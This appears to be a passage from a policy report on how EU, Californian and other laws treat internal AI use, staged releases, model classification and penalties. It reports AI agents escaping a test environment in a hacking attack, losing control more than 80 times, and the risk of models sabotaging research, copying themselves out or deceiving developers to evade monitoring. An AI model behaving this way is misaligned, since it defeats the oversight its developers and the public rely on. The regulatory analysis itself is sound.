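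The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The Commission thus treats internal use beyond the limits of the exclusion as enough to place a model on the market, and it will base its enforcement on this reading. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Its interpretation is not binding, however, and the FAQ gives no test for when an internal process is essential. Whether a process is essential is also unclear when a provider uses an unreleased teacher model for distillation.

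### The exemptions for research and for work before release

The Act exempts models and systems built and put into service specifically for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow, so a company that uses the same model for research and for answering customers' emails can't rely on it. Recital 25 confirms that other systems used in research remain under the Act, and it treats product-oriented research separately from scientific research.

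But the Act defines neither kind of research. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while its definition of product-oriented research includes developing a product or scaling up its production. Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, the scale of the research and its purpose.

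Researchers sometimes train small models to deceive or misbehave so that they can study the behaviour safely. They also train models to make the internal computations easier to understand. Pistillo classes both as scientific research. He considers work on better reinforcement learning or more efficient use of chips product-oriented, because it directly helps a company build its next model.

Scale and purpose both have problems as criteria for scientific research. Some scientific research is enormous, such as the work at the particle physics laboratory CERN. The EU's data protection regulation sets no limit on scale and counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Purpose is hard to judge in advance. A model might discover a new way of training neural networks in a purely scientific project, which the company might then use in a product a year later.

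Another exemption covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a provider places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. These provisions clearly cover ordinary development experiments, but they may not cover every stage of training.

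How long the exemption lasts depends on whether giving a system to staff counts as putting it into service. If it does, the exemption ends when staff start using the system for their work. If only outside release counts, a company can keep a model exempt for as long as it continues developing it.

### A model that writes code for its successor

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model with systemic risk to write and test code for training its next commercial model. The table applies the main provisions to this case.

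| Provision | Case for coverage | Case against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Putting into service | The company supplies the coding system for its own use | This concerns systems, and the company may use it only outside the Union |
| Placing on the market | The company uses the model in a commercial business | Nobody outside the company can obtain the model |
| Integration rule in recital 97 | The company has built the model into a working system and put it into service | The rule appears only in the preamble |
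| Exclusion for purely internal processes | The model is essential to the company's next product | Customers' present services would continue without it |
| Scientific research | The research aims at a commercial product | Some of the work may produce general scientific knowledge |
| Activity before release | Staff already rely on the model for real work | The company is still developing and testing it |

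The case for covering an internal model is strong if the developer's engineers work in the EU and depend on the model. The model then has a product-oriented purpose, the company has integrated it into a system, and its work is hard to separate from the commercial service. If the model also maintains software that customers now use, the company would struggle to argue that it is not essential.

The case is much weaker if every engineer works in California, because the company isn't then using the system in the Union and the code may never leave its American data centres. A regulator could argue that the next model is an output of the coding model, so selling it in Europe means using that output there. But this would treat a whole new model as an output of one of the tools that helped build it, whereas Pistillo's example involves research results that staff use in the Union.

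The coding model also differs from another internal model that only makes occasional suggestions. A developer could stop using the second model with little effect on its products. The Act sets no threshold for how much of the work a model must do before the process becomes essential.

### What California requires for internal use

California's legislators named internal use separately from release in SB 53. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies four points at which the law places duties on large frontier developers.

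- In its safety framework, the developer must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- It must review its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
- When it reports a critical safety incident, it must state whether the incident was associated with internal use.
- It must send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of internal-use risk, by default every three months.

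The developer can propose another reasonable schedule for the summaries. New York's law has nearly identical provisions.

These rules remove most of the uncertainty in the EU text. A large developer can't avoid them by arguing that nobody outside the company has the model, or that its staff use the model only for research. But smaller developers don't have to provide the framework or the summaries, even if their internal models are just as capable.

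The law doesn't define "extensively." If 20 researchers spend all day running a model that has access to the company's training code, that use could count as extensive because of what the model does, or as limited because so few people use it. The required assessments also cover only catastrophic risk, so they needn't include a model whose worst likely effect is $100 million of damage, a tenth of the law's minimum.

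The summaries are confidential, which makes sense because they might describe weaknesses in a company's security. But the public can't see which models a company uses internally or compare its assessments with what later happened.

SB 53 is unusually explicit about internal use. Before California enacted it, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the EU. They found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. This shows that legislators have often left room for a broader reading, though a court might not accept it. Some of the texts were only proposals, and the researchers were looking for interpretations that could cover internal use.

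### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, regularly grades AI companies on safety. In its grading, it asks whether outside experts finished their safety tests before or after "broad internal deployment", which it defines as many teams having access to a model for normal use.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI answered that the external tests came afterwards, and one other company said they came before. The table compares the answers with those from the two previous surveys. "Partly before" means that external tests for hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came first, but other tests may not have.

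| Survey | Companies that responded | Before | Partly before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Zhipu AI, xAI, OpenAI | None | One | One |
| Winter 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | One | One | One |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI, Z.ai, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta | One | None | One (OpenAI) |

The question applied only to companies that had reported external tests, so there are fewer answers than respondents, and far too few to show a trend. A company that answered "after" may still have had its own staff test the model beforehand. The survey doesn't show how long employees used a model before the outside tests ended.

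The survey also asked what safety testing companies require before broad internal use. In winter 2025, one company had no formal requirements, while another said it took the same care as for an external release. In the 2026 survey, one company said its formal requirements for internal use were less strict than those for release.

In both 2025 surveys, OpenAI answered this question by referring to its rule that models at or approaching the Critical level need extra safeguards during development. In 2026, it wrote that internal deployment already becomes a concern at High cyber capability, because a model with that ability and enough autonomy might sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers. It said a monitoring system now reviewed the reasoning and actions of its standard internal coding agents and alerted staff to suspicious behaviour. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless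 recommended that OpenAI evaluate internal risks before broad use rather than afterwards.

It also asked whether companies had a written policy of notifying outside authorities about a model too dangerous to release. One company had no such policy, and another would notify only a regulator. Google DeepMind said it "aims to" share information with the appropriate government authorities if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but this wording does not commit it to doing so.

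The companies described their own practices, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledges that the institute can't verify such claims. The 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June, so the companies' answers also predate the Hugging Face attack.

### Whether a model under evaluation is in use

The attack began in a test environment, so it is hard to classify as testing or internal use. OpenAI could say it was only testing the model, while a critic could say that running an autonomous model with powerful tools counts as using it. Both may be right, because OpenAI described the model mainly responsible as one for internal research.

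Under the EU AI Act, the exemption for testing before release would probably apply if the evaluation was the model's only use. If other teams already relied on the model for their work, OpenAI may have put it into service, and on Pistillo's reading the exemption would have ended then. The duties on models would still depend on whether recital 97 covered the work.

Under California's SB 53, evaluating a model inside the company isn't deployment. The law doesn't define internal use, but the term's ordinary meaning includes running a model to measure its abilities. A developer's framework must also address models that circumvent oversight, and an escape from a test environment is close to that. If evaluations didn't count as internal use, a developer's summaries could leave out the stage where this attack began.

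The duty to report an incident is narrower. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain security failures and losses of control that cause death or injury. An attack that only exposed data or disrupted computers would meet none of these conditions. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

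OpenAI might argue that the exclusion applied because the model was taking a hacking test. But a test designed to make a model attack a simulated target isn't necessarily designed to make it deceive OpenAI. A regulator would still have to show that the model had used deception against the company and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. If both were true, OpenAI had to report the incident within 15 days.

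The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force. The EU requires providers to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, but only if the AI Act covers the model. All these duties also depend on whether the model counts as a frontier or systemic-risk model, and OpenAI described its size too vaguely to settle that. In California, the duty to submit a periodic summary is more likely to have applied than the duty to report an incident, provided that evaluation counts as internal use.

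### Reviewing internal models without reviewing every experiment

Researchers at a frontier company may train and discard many experimental models. If each one needed a full risk assessment, they would spend much of their time on paperwork about models that pose little danger. The burden would also fall on safety research, which sometimes requires training models to misbehave. Monitoring takes extra computing power too, as OpenAI found in August. A company might respond by doing fewer experiments or by testing its models less often.

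Proponents of reviewing internal models usually argue that only some need it. Stix and colleagues limit their proposals to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, because small, specialised ones rarely pose severe risks. They also propose several levels of staff access and, for the most advanced systems, a confidential system card before internal use begins. METR asks for tests of dangerous capabilities before "widespread internal usage", which would exempt early experiments.

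A rule could also depend on how many copies of a model are running, how long they act without human approval, and what they can access. A researcher who questions a model on an isolated computer would have to do little more than record the experiment. Running a thousand copies that can change training code and use the internet would require testing the model and setting up monitoring beforehand, even if only one employee started them.

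A company could still divide a large project among small teams or describe broad use as development access. Counting employees would be especially unreliable, because one person can now direct many autonomous agents. The access a developer intends to give a model may not match what the model can reach. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the models were supposed to be confined to a test environment. A review would have to check before the test begins that the confinement works.

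## Previews, experiments, pilots and limited releases

Companies often give outsiders access to a model in stages. They may call the early stages an experiment, a preview, a beta or a pilot, and reserve the word "launch" for a later one. If a reporting duty begins at launch, the name of a stage can affect when the public learns the results of safety tests.

### What the labels tell a user

"Experimental" means the developer may change or withdraw the product. "Beta" means the product is nearly finished but probably still has faults. A preview comes before the finished version, and with a "research preview" the developer also wants to learn from how people use it. A pilot is a trial, usually for a set time or in one place. "Limited access" means the developer chooses who can use the model, whether that is ten organisations or ten thousand. None of these terms limits what the model can do,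 and a preview may be the most capable model a company has.

Google used several of these labels in the spring of 2025. In its May announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Google described Deep Think, a new reasoning mode, as "experimental" and offered it only to trusted testers. Two months earlier, it had given the same label to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hundreds of millions of people could soon use. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was open to everyone in the Gemini app weeks before Google planned to make it "generally available". Google used that phrase for versions stable enough for other companies to build products on.

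### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025 and claimed that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a report by the campaign group PauseAI, says anyone could use the model free of charge from that day. TIME reported that within days Google had rolled it out to all its free users and written on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap". Google published no model card. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that week that the word "safety" didn't appear in the announcement.

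On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because the release was "experimental". She said Google released such models in a limited way, collected feedback and improved them, and would publish a model card at the production launch. Many software companies work like this, but a release to hundreds of millions of people isn't limited in any ordinary sense.

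Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long and, according to PauseAI, didn't mention outside testers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have decided to withhold results until a model reached all its users. He also worried about Google's plan to publish a full report only "once per model family", because a fine-tuned version can behave very differently from the model it came from.

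On 28 April Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included results on dangerous capabilities and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June, about three months after the release.

In a footnote to the 9 May version of the card, Google explained that the model it had been calling "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and that "Preview" now meant a newer version. Google had therefore labelled the 25 March model as both an experiment and a preview. It published a card for that model while the model was still unfinished, which weakens Doshi's explanation. This was also earlier than Google's stated policy required.

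### Which tests came before the release

The spokesperson's statement of 2 April mentioned two types of pre-release test, "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Development evaluations track a model during and after training, while staff outside the development team run assurance evaluations. Google's May card describes both separately from the tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which cover weapons, hacking, AI research and deception. The statement therefore doesn't establish that Google had finished the framework tests by 25 March.

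Google may have thought it didn't need to. For each dangerous capability, it sets an alert threshold well below the level that would require stronger safeguards. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach that level. The company wrote in the May card that its tests of the older Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any of these levels.

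According to Google's own results, that prediction was right. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which Google took as a sign that models might reach the full level "in the foreseeable future". The company planned to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. People outside Google had been using the model for 34 days when it published the framework results. The results gave no reason to withdraw the model, but a government or a security team would have wanted the information sooner.

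### What Google had promised

Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The critics relied mainly on two voluntary commitments, neither of which mentions experimental releases or production launches.

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies including Google promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. A company that lets anyone use a model for free has released it publicly, even if it calls the model a preview or an experiment.

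The promise covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so whether it applied to the March model is slightly more debatable. According to Google's May model card, the March model scored 84 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond, ahead of Grok 3 at about 80 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 78. On a test of fixing real software problems, Claude scored 70 percent and Google's model scored 64. Google could have argued that its model was not more powerful overall, but it had just told customers that it was.

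Google had a better defence, which was that companies promised to publish reports but didn't say when. A report three weeks or even three months late could therefore satisfy the text. Critics could argue that the results should come out before the product, because the introduction to the commitments describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and says that this means testing them and making the results public. But the introduction states general principles, and the detailed promise about reports doesn't repeat the word "before".

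The second set of promises came from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Google and 15 other organisations undertook to do the following, among other things:

- assess a frontier model's risks "before deploying" it, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate";
- publicly report its capabilities and limitations;
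- explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks.

The first item sets the timing of the assessment, not of its publication. Google said it had tested the model before release, which would at least partly satisfy this item. PauseAI accused the company of violating only the "spirit" of this item, but of explicitly violating the one about outsiders. The second charge is stronger because "if at all" means that a company should disclose when no outsiders took part, and in April Google didn't answer direct questions about whether British or American government testers had examined the model. Google could still argue that the text requires a general explanation of its process, not a list of testers for each model.

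On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that PauseAI published. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested its models, including Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release, and that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model. Testing after release doesn't clearly break the Seoul commitments, because they require outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and Google's home government, as they define it, is American, not British.

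Calling the model "experimental" did little to support Google's case, because the commitments cover experimental models that the public can use. But the commitments set no date for the safety report. The parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable.

### OpenAI's deep research

OpenAI had been late with a system card a few weeks earlier. In February 2025 it released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, and published the system card 22 days later, according to TIME. The company said it had done rigorous safety tests before the release, and gave Transformer's author some information about the tests when he asked.

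In April, OpenAI listed deep research among the releases for which it had published safety findings, so it evidently thought the tool deserved a report. It could have argued that the White House promise covered only models, and that deep research was a new product and not a "new significant model". The report's delay was as long as Google's, which suggests that a company can publish late even without labelling a release "experimental". Writing up test results takes time, and companies don't usually delay a launch for it.

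### When a trial is a deployment in California

SB 53 now sets a deadline, which the voluntary promises lacked. According to the text in AGORA's database, a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new frontier model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken more than 10^26 operations to train and the law had been in force, publishing the report 22 days after deployment would have violated it.

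Google would then have had to rely on the law's exclusion for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Doshi described the release as a way to gather feedback and improve the model, which comes close to that exclusion. But a regulator could point out that the post on X gave wide access as the goal, and that most users were simply using a chatbot. Nearly every developer learns something from its users, so if collecting feedback were enough to qualify, almost no release would count as a deployment.

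The law refers to making a model available "for the primary purpose of" evaluation, which suggests that the developer's purpose in giving access is what matters. A court would probably infer that purpose from the company's conduct, such as whether users had agreed to test anything, whether they paid, and whether the company had a plan for using what they found.

The definition of deployment does not depend on the number of users. It covers a company that sells access to a single customer, but not one that recruits 10,000 people to attack a model and report its faults. A large number of users is only evidence about the company's purpose. A company is unlikely to need 100 million evaluators, but 300 businesses could be either evaluators or customers.

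A large developer's report must also state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Google's first card, which did not mention outside testers, would probably not have met this requirement. The April update might have met it without naming the testers.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Most people couldn't use it, although Google had used the word "preview" for a model with a very large audience. The parliamentarians' definition of deployment would not have covered such a release, because the public had no access.

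Under SB 53, whether Anthropic deployed the model depends on how the selected organisations used it. If a bank used the model to find weaknesses in its own software, it was using the model for its own benefit, and Anthropic had deployed it. If a security firm studied the model to measure how well it could hack, that access falls under the exclusion. If an organisation did both, the classification depends on which purpose was primary when Anthropic granted access. One ordinary user is enough to make a release a deployment, so a restricted release to a mixed group would normally count as one from the day the first ordinary user started work.

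OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is easier to classify because OpenAI presented it as the start of a release, and customers who use a model for their work are third parties. The company gave selected customers access on 3 September 2026 and planned to widen access in stages. The transparency report would therefore have been due by 3 September, not when access became general. Both answers depend on the assumption that the models took more than 10^26 operations to train. That is likely for models this capable, but outsiders can't confirm it from capability alone.

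The EU's definition of placing a model on the market has no exception for previews or small customer groups. If one of Astra's first customers received access in France for its business, OpenAI placed the model on the EU market at that point. The same would be true of Mythos Preview. If every participant was outside the EU, neither company had yet placed its model on the EU market, although a participant that used the model's output in Europe would complicate this.

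Giving the public in Europe free access, as Google did in March 2025, would also count, though the duties on general-purpose models didn't apply until that August. A provider could cite the Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market, but that argument gets weaker once people outside the company rely on the model for ordinary tasks. Restricting access doesn't necessarily postpone the notification to the Commission, because the two-week period can start long before anyone outside the company has used the model.

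### When stages make a release safer

Releasing a model to a small group first lets a developer find faults before they affect millions of people. The developer can also check who the users are, watch what they do and withdraw access quickly. Google said it restricted Deep Think in May 2025 because it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and wanted feedback from testers before a wider release. If a model can find weaknesses in software, early access may also give defenders time to repair their systems.

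A developer can't summarise what independent testers found until those testers have used the model, so a law that required the full report before any outside access would make the report worse. SB 53's exclusion avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have benefited from a stage of outside testing before release, since the UK institute received the model only after the public did.

Releasing a model in stages can also postpone a safety review. Suppose a company gives a model to 1,000 businesses in January, 100,000 in March and everyone in June, and publishes its safety report in June because it regards the earlier stages as trials. By then 100,000 businesses have used the model for three months without the report. Under SB 53, the report was due in January if the businesses were mainly using the model for their own work. Under a voluntary promise tied to a "production launch", the company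 could wait until June, and could wait longer by calling the next stage a preview.

Releasing a model in stages is a safeguard if the company widens access only after checking what the previous group found, and has sometimes delayed a stage because of those findings, rather than expanding on a marketing schedule while the tests stay the same. Limiting access to a vetted group also doesn't protect against dangers that exist before release, such as theft of the weights, and a single careless or malicious customer can do serious damage with a capable enough model.

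### Limits by scale and by audience

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, treats pilots differently from SB 53. The memorandum covers federal agencies' own use of AI. For "high-impact" uses, which significantly affect people's rights or safety, agencies must follow minimum practices that include testing before deployment and an impact assessment. A pilot is exempt from these requirements if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. As further conditions, people should be able to opt in with proper notice where possible, and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

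The memorandum sets no numerical threshold for "limited", so an agency could argue about whether a year-long trial in three cities qualifies. But the certificate creates a record, and the officer who signs it takes responsibility for the classification. A developer that relies on SB 53's exclusion for evaluation doesn't have to tell anyone. The memorandum applies to agencies using AI and puts no duty on a company that tests its own model with the public.

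China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Providers whose public-facing services could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't specify how many invited users a service can have before it counts as offered to the public.

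The table shows how these rules and the White House commitments apply to three releases of the same large model. The row for M-25-21 applies if a federal agency is running the trial for a high-impact use.

| Rule | Free "experimental" access for millions | 50 businesses using it for their work | 10 evaluators looking for faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Public release | Probably not public | Not public |
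| California SB 53 | Deployed, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation | Deployed | Not deployed |
| EU AI Act | On the market if supplied in the Union | On the market if any business receives it in the Union | Probably still testing |
| M-25-21 | Too large for a pilot | Could be a pilot if it meets the conditions | Could be a pilot if it meets the conditions |
| China's 2023 measures | Service to the public | Probably exempt | Exempt |

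Chinese companies have tested chatbots with invited users before opening them to everyone. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and at first admitted only people with invitation codes. It opened the service to the public on 31 August, after receiving government approval.

The invitation stage lasted more than five months, but the measures were in force for only the last 16 days. Baidu therefore can't have chosen invitations in March to stay outside rules that had not been finalized, though it may well have expected something like them. It also had commercial reasons to start small, since a new chatbot needs a lot of computing power and its mistakes are embarrassing. Once the measures applied, a company in Baidu's position had another reason to keep a service invitation-only until approval, and Chinese regulators may have preferred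 that to an unreviewed public launch.

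## Who decides the category and how errors are found

A developer makes the first decision about its model's category, and often nobody else reviews that decision. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model in California. Its logs record 9.6 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and reinforcement learning, and another 1 × 10^25 for generating private training data. Its lawyers conclude that SB 53 doesn't count the operations used to generate data and that the model is therefore not a frontier model, so the company files nothing. Even if a court would have disagreed, the error may never be found.

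If the engineers had miscounted, only a colleague would have been likely to notice. The lawyers' reasoning is probably in a privileged memo, so outsiders don't know there was any doubt. California's Office of Emergency Services receives nothing, and it has no list of training runs to check against the filings it does receive. Competitors and researchers can see that a capable model lacks a transparency report only if the company releases the model. Filing needlessly is a much easier mistake to correct, because the regulator then knows about the model.

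### Notification and designation in the EU

A model one-tenth the size would raise the same question at the EU threshold, but the European Commission counts private generated data, so in the Commission's view the provider must notify it of the model. The provider can argue in the notification that the model, because of its specific characteristics, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the category. The provider has to disclose the model to make this argument, so the regulator learns about the doubtful case.

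If a provider doesn't notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The criteria in the AI Act include the model's size, training data, compute, test results and reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Several of these criteria are hard to apply to an unreleased model, which has no business users and no public test scores. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons.

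The Act also lets the Commission check models that providers place below the threshold. Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market must generally record the training compute in their technical documentation and hand it over on request. Arab 48 notes that some open-source models are exempt from documentation duties, but not those with systemic risk. An open-source provider that wrongly puts its model below the threshold may therefore also believe it is exempt from keeping the record that would reveal the mistake. The Commission could still ask for the figure, and anyone can count the parameters of a model whose weights are public.

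The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require a provider to reduce risks. Its spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

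The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission didn't name the recipients at first, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic among them.

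These requests are the only enforcement publicly reported up to early December 2026, and they aren't findings that a company broke the law. They can still help expose a misclassified model. A provider that stays silent has made no false statement, but once the AI Office asks, it has to answer and risks a fine if the answer is incorrect or misleading. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office expects companies to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. The office has also opened tools for complaints and whistleblowers, and a reporting channel for companies that build on other providers' models.

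A company's own classification can also remove an outside check. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which most leading developers have signed, outside evaluators should test each new model with systemic risk. But as Kodama and Chen note, signatories don't have to hire them for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer makes that comparison before any outsider has tested the new model. Companies that haven't signed the code can expect more requests from the AI Office, including for details of how they modify their models.

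### Lawsuits and fines

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue over a missing report. The penalty depends on the violation's severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, the maximum penalty is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares these limits with the revenue of two developers, treating a euro as equal to a dollar. The smaller developer has revenue of $500 million, the threshold above which both states treat a developer as large.

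| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | 3 percent | 3 percent |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2 percent | 0.005 percent |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 0.2 percent, then 0.6 percent | 0.005 percent, then 0.015 percent |

A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum state penalty for one violation, about every 26 minutes. The EU maximum would cost it 11 days' revenue. If the company failed to publish its framework and one transparency report and also missed four quarterly summaries, a court might count six state violations. The maximum state penalty would then be $6 million, which is only 0.03 percent of revenue. Bad publicity and the demands of a lawsuit would probably worry such a company more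 than the fine.

Smaller developers risk even less under SB 53. The penalty clause, as Kodama and Chen quote it, covers only large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue must publish a transparency report on a new frontier model, but the clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

The state could try to use a more general law, as it did against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance through unsafe testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. Neither claim in itself depends on how much compute a model took or whether OpenAI had deployed it, so the state may not need to settle the model's category.

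California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a combined $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, which could cost far more.

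The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the attorney general's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims. The state's investigation did produce the figure of 80 incidents, but the state opened it only in response to a public attack.

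Illinois will use auditors as well as prosecutors once yearly audits begin in 2028. An auditor with access to training logs could notice that a company had left a model off its list of frontier models. But if the audit only covers whether the company followed its framework, the auditor may take that list as given. A company that decides it has never trained a frontier model won't hire an auditor, so audits can more easily catch a mistake about a developer's second frontier model than about its first.

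### What employees can report

Employees can know things outsiders don't, such as why a training run stopped just below a threshold. SB 53 protects California-based staff who assess or manage safety risks if they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need reasonable cause for their belief but don't have to be right. A separate California statute covers employees in any role who report a violation of law to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to correct it. New York and Illinois also have general laws against retaliation, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected staff whose contracts come under EU law.

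Large developers in California must also let these risk staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation. An internal report could lead the company to correct an honest miscount before anyone outside hears of it.

Many classification questions are hard for a whistleblower to settle. An engineer may know that a model took 1.06 × 10^26 operations if generated data counts, but not whether the law counts it. Another may see 300 businesses using a preview without knowing what purpose the company's lawyers recorded for it. In a large company, the person who knows the compute total may never see the filings. An employee who suspects a mistake therefore has to judge a legal question before deciding whether to risk their career by reporting it.

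Whom an employee reports to also matters. The two California provisions cover reports to public authorities and certain people inside the company, but neither mentions outside evaluators or journalists. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

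OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their open letter. It also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes its statement at length). Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right, and the published dispute isn't about a model's legal category. But whichever account is true, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

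### Estimates from outside

OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated it at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. GPT-4 was therefore probably above the EU threshold of 10^25 and almost certainly below the states' threshold of 10^26. But because the interval includes the EU threshold, the estimate alone would be weak evidence for a fine in Europe.

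The range is wide because several uncertainties multiply. Suppose researchers believe that a company used between 20,000 and 30,000 H100 chips for 80 to 120 days at 30 to 45 percent of their peak speed. The lowest values give 4.1 × 10^25 operations and the highest give 1.4 × 10^26. Each assumption is fairly precise, yet the result could be on either side of the state threshold. Outside estimates work well only for models far from a threshold, but developers have the most room to argue about what counts when a model is close to one. Researchers also can't make an estimate for a model they don't know exists.

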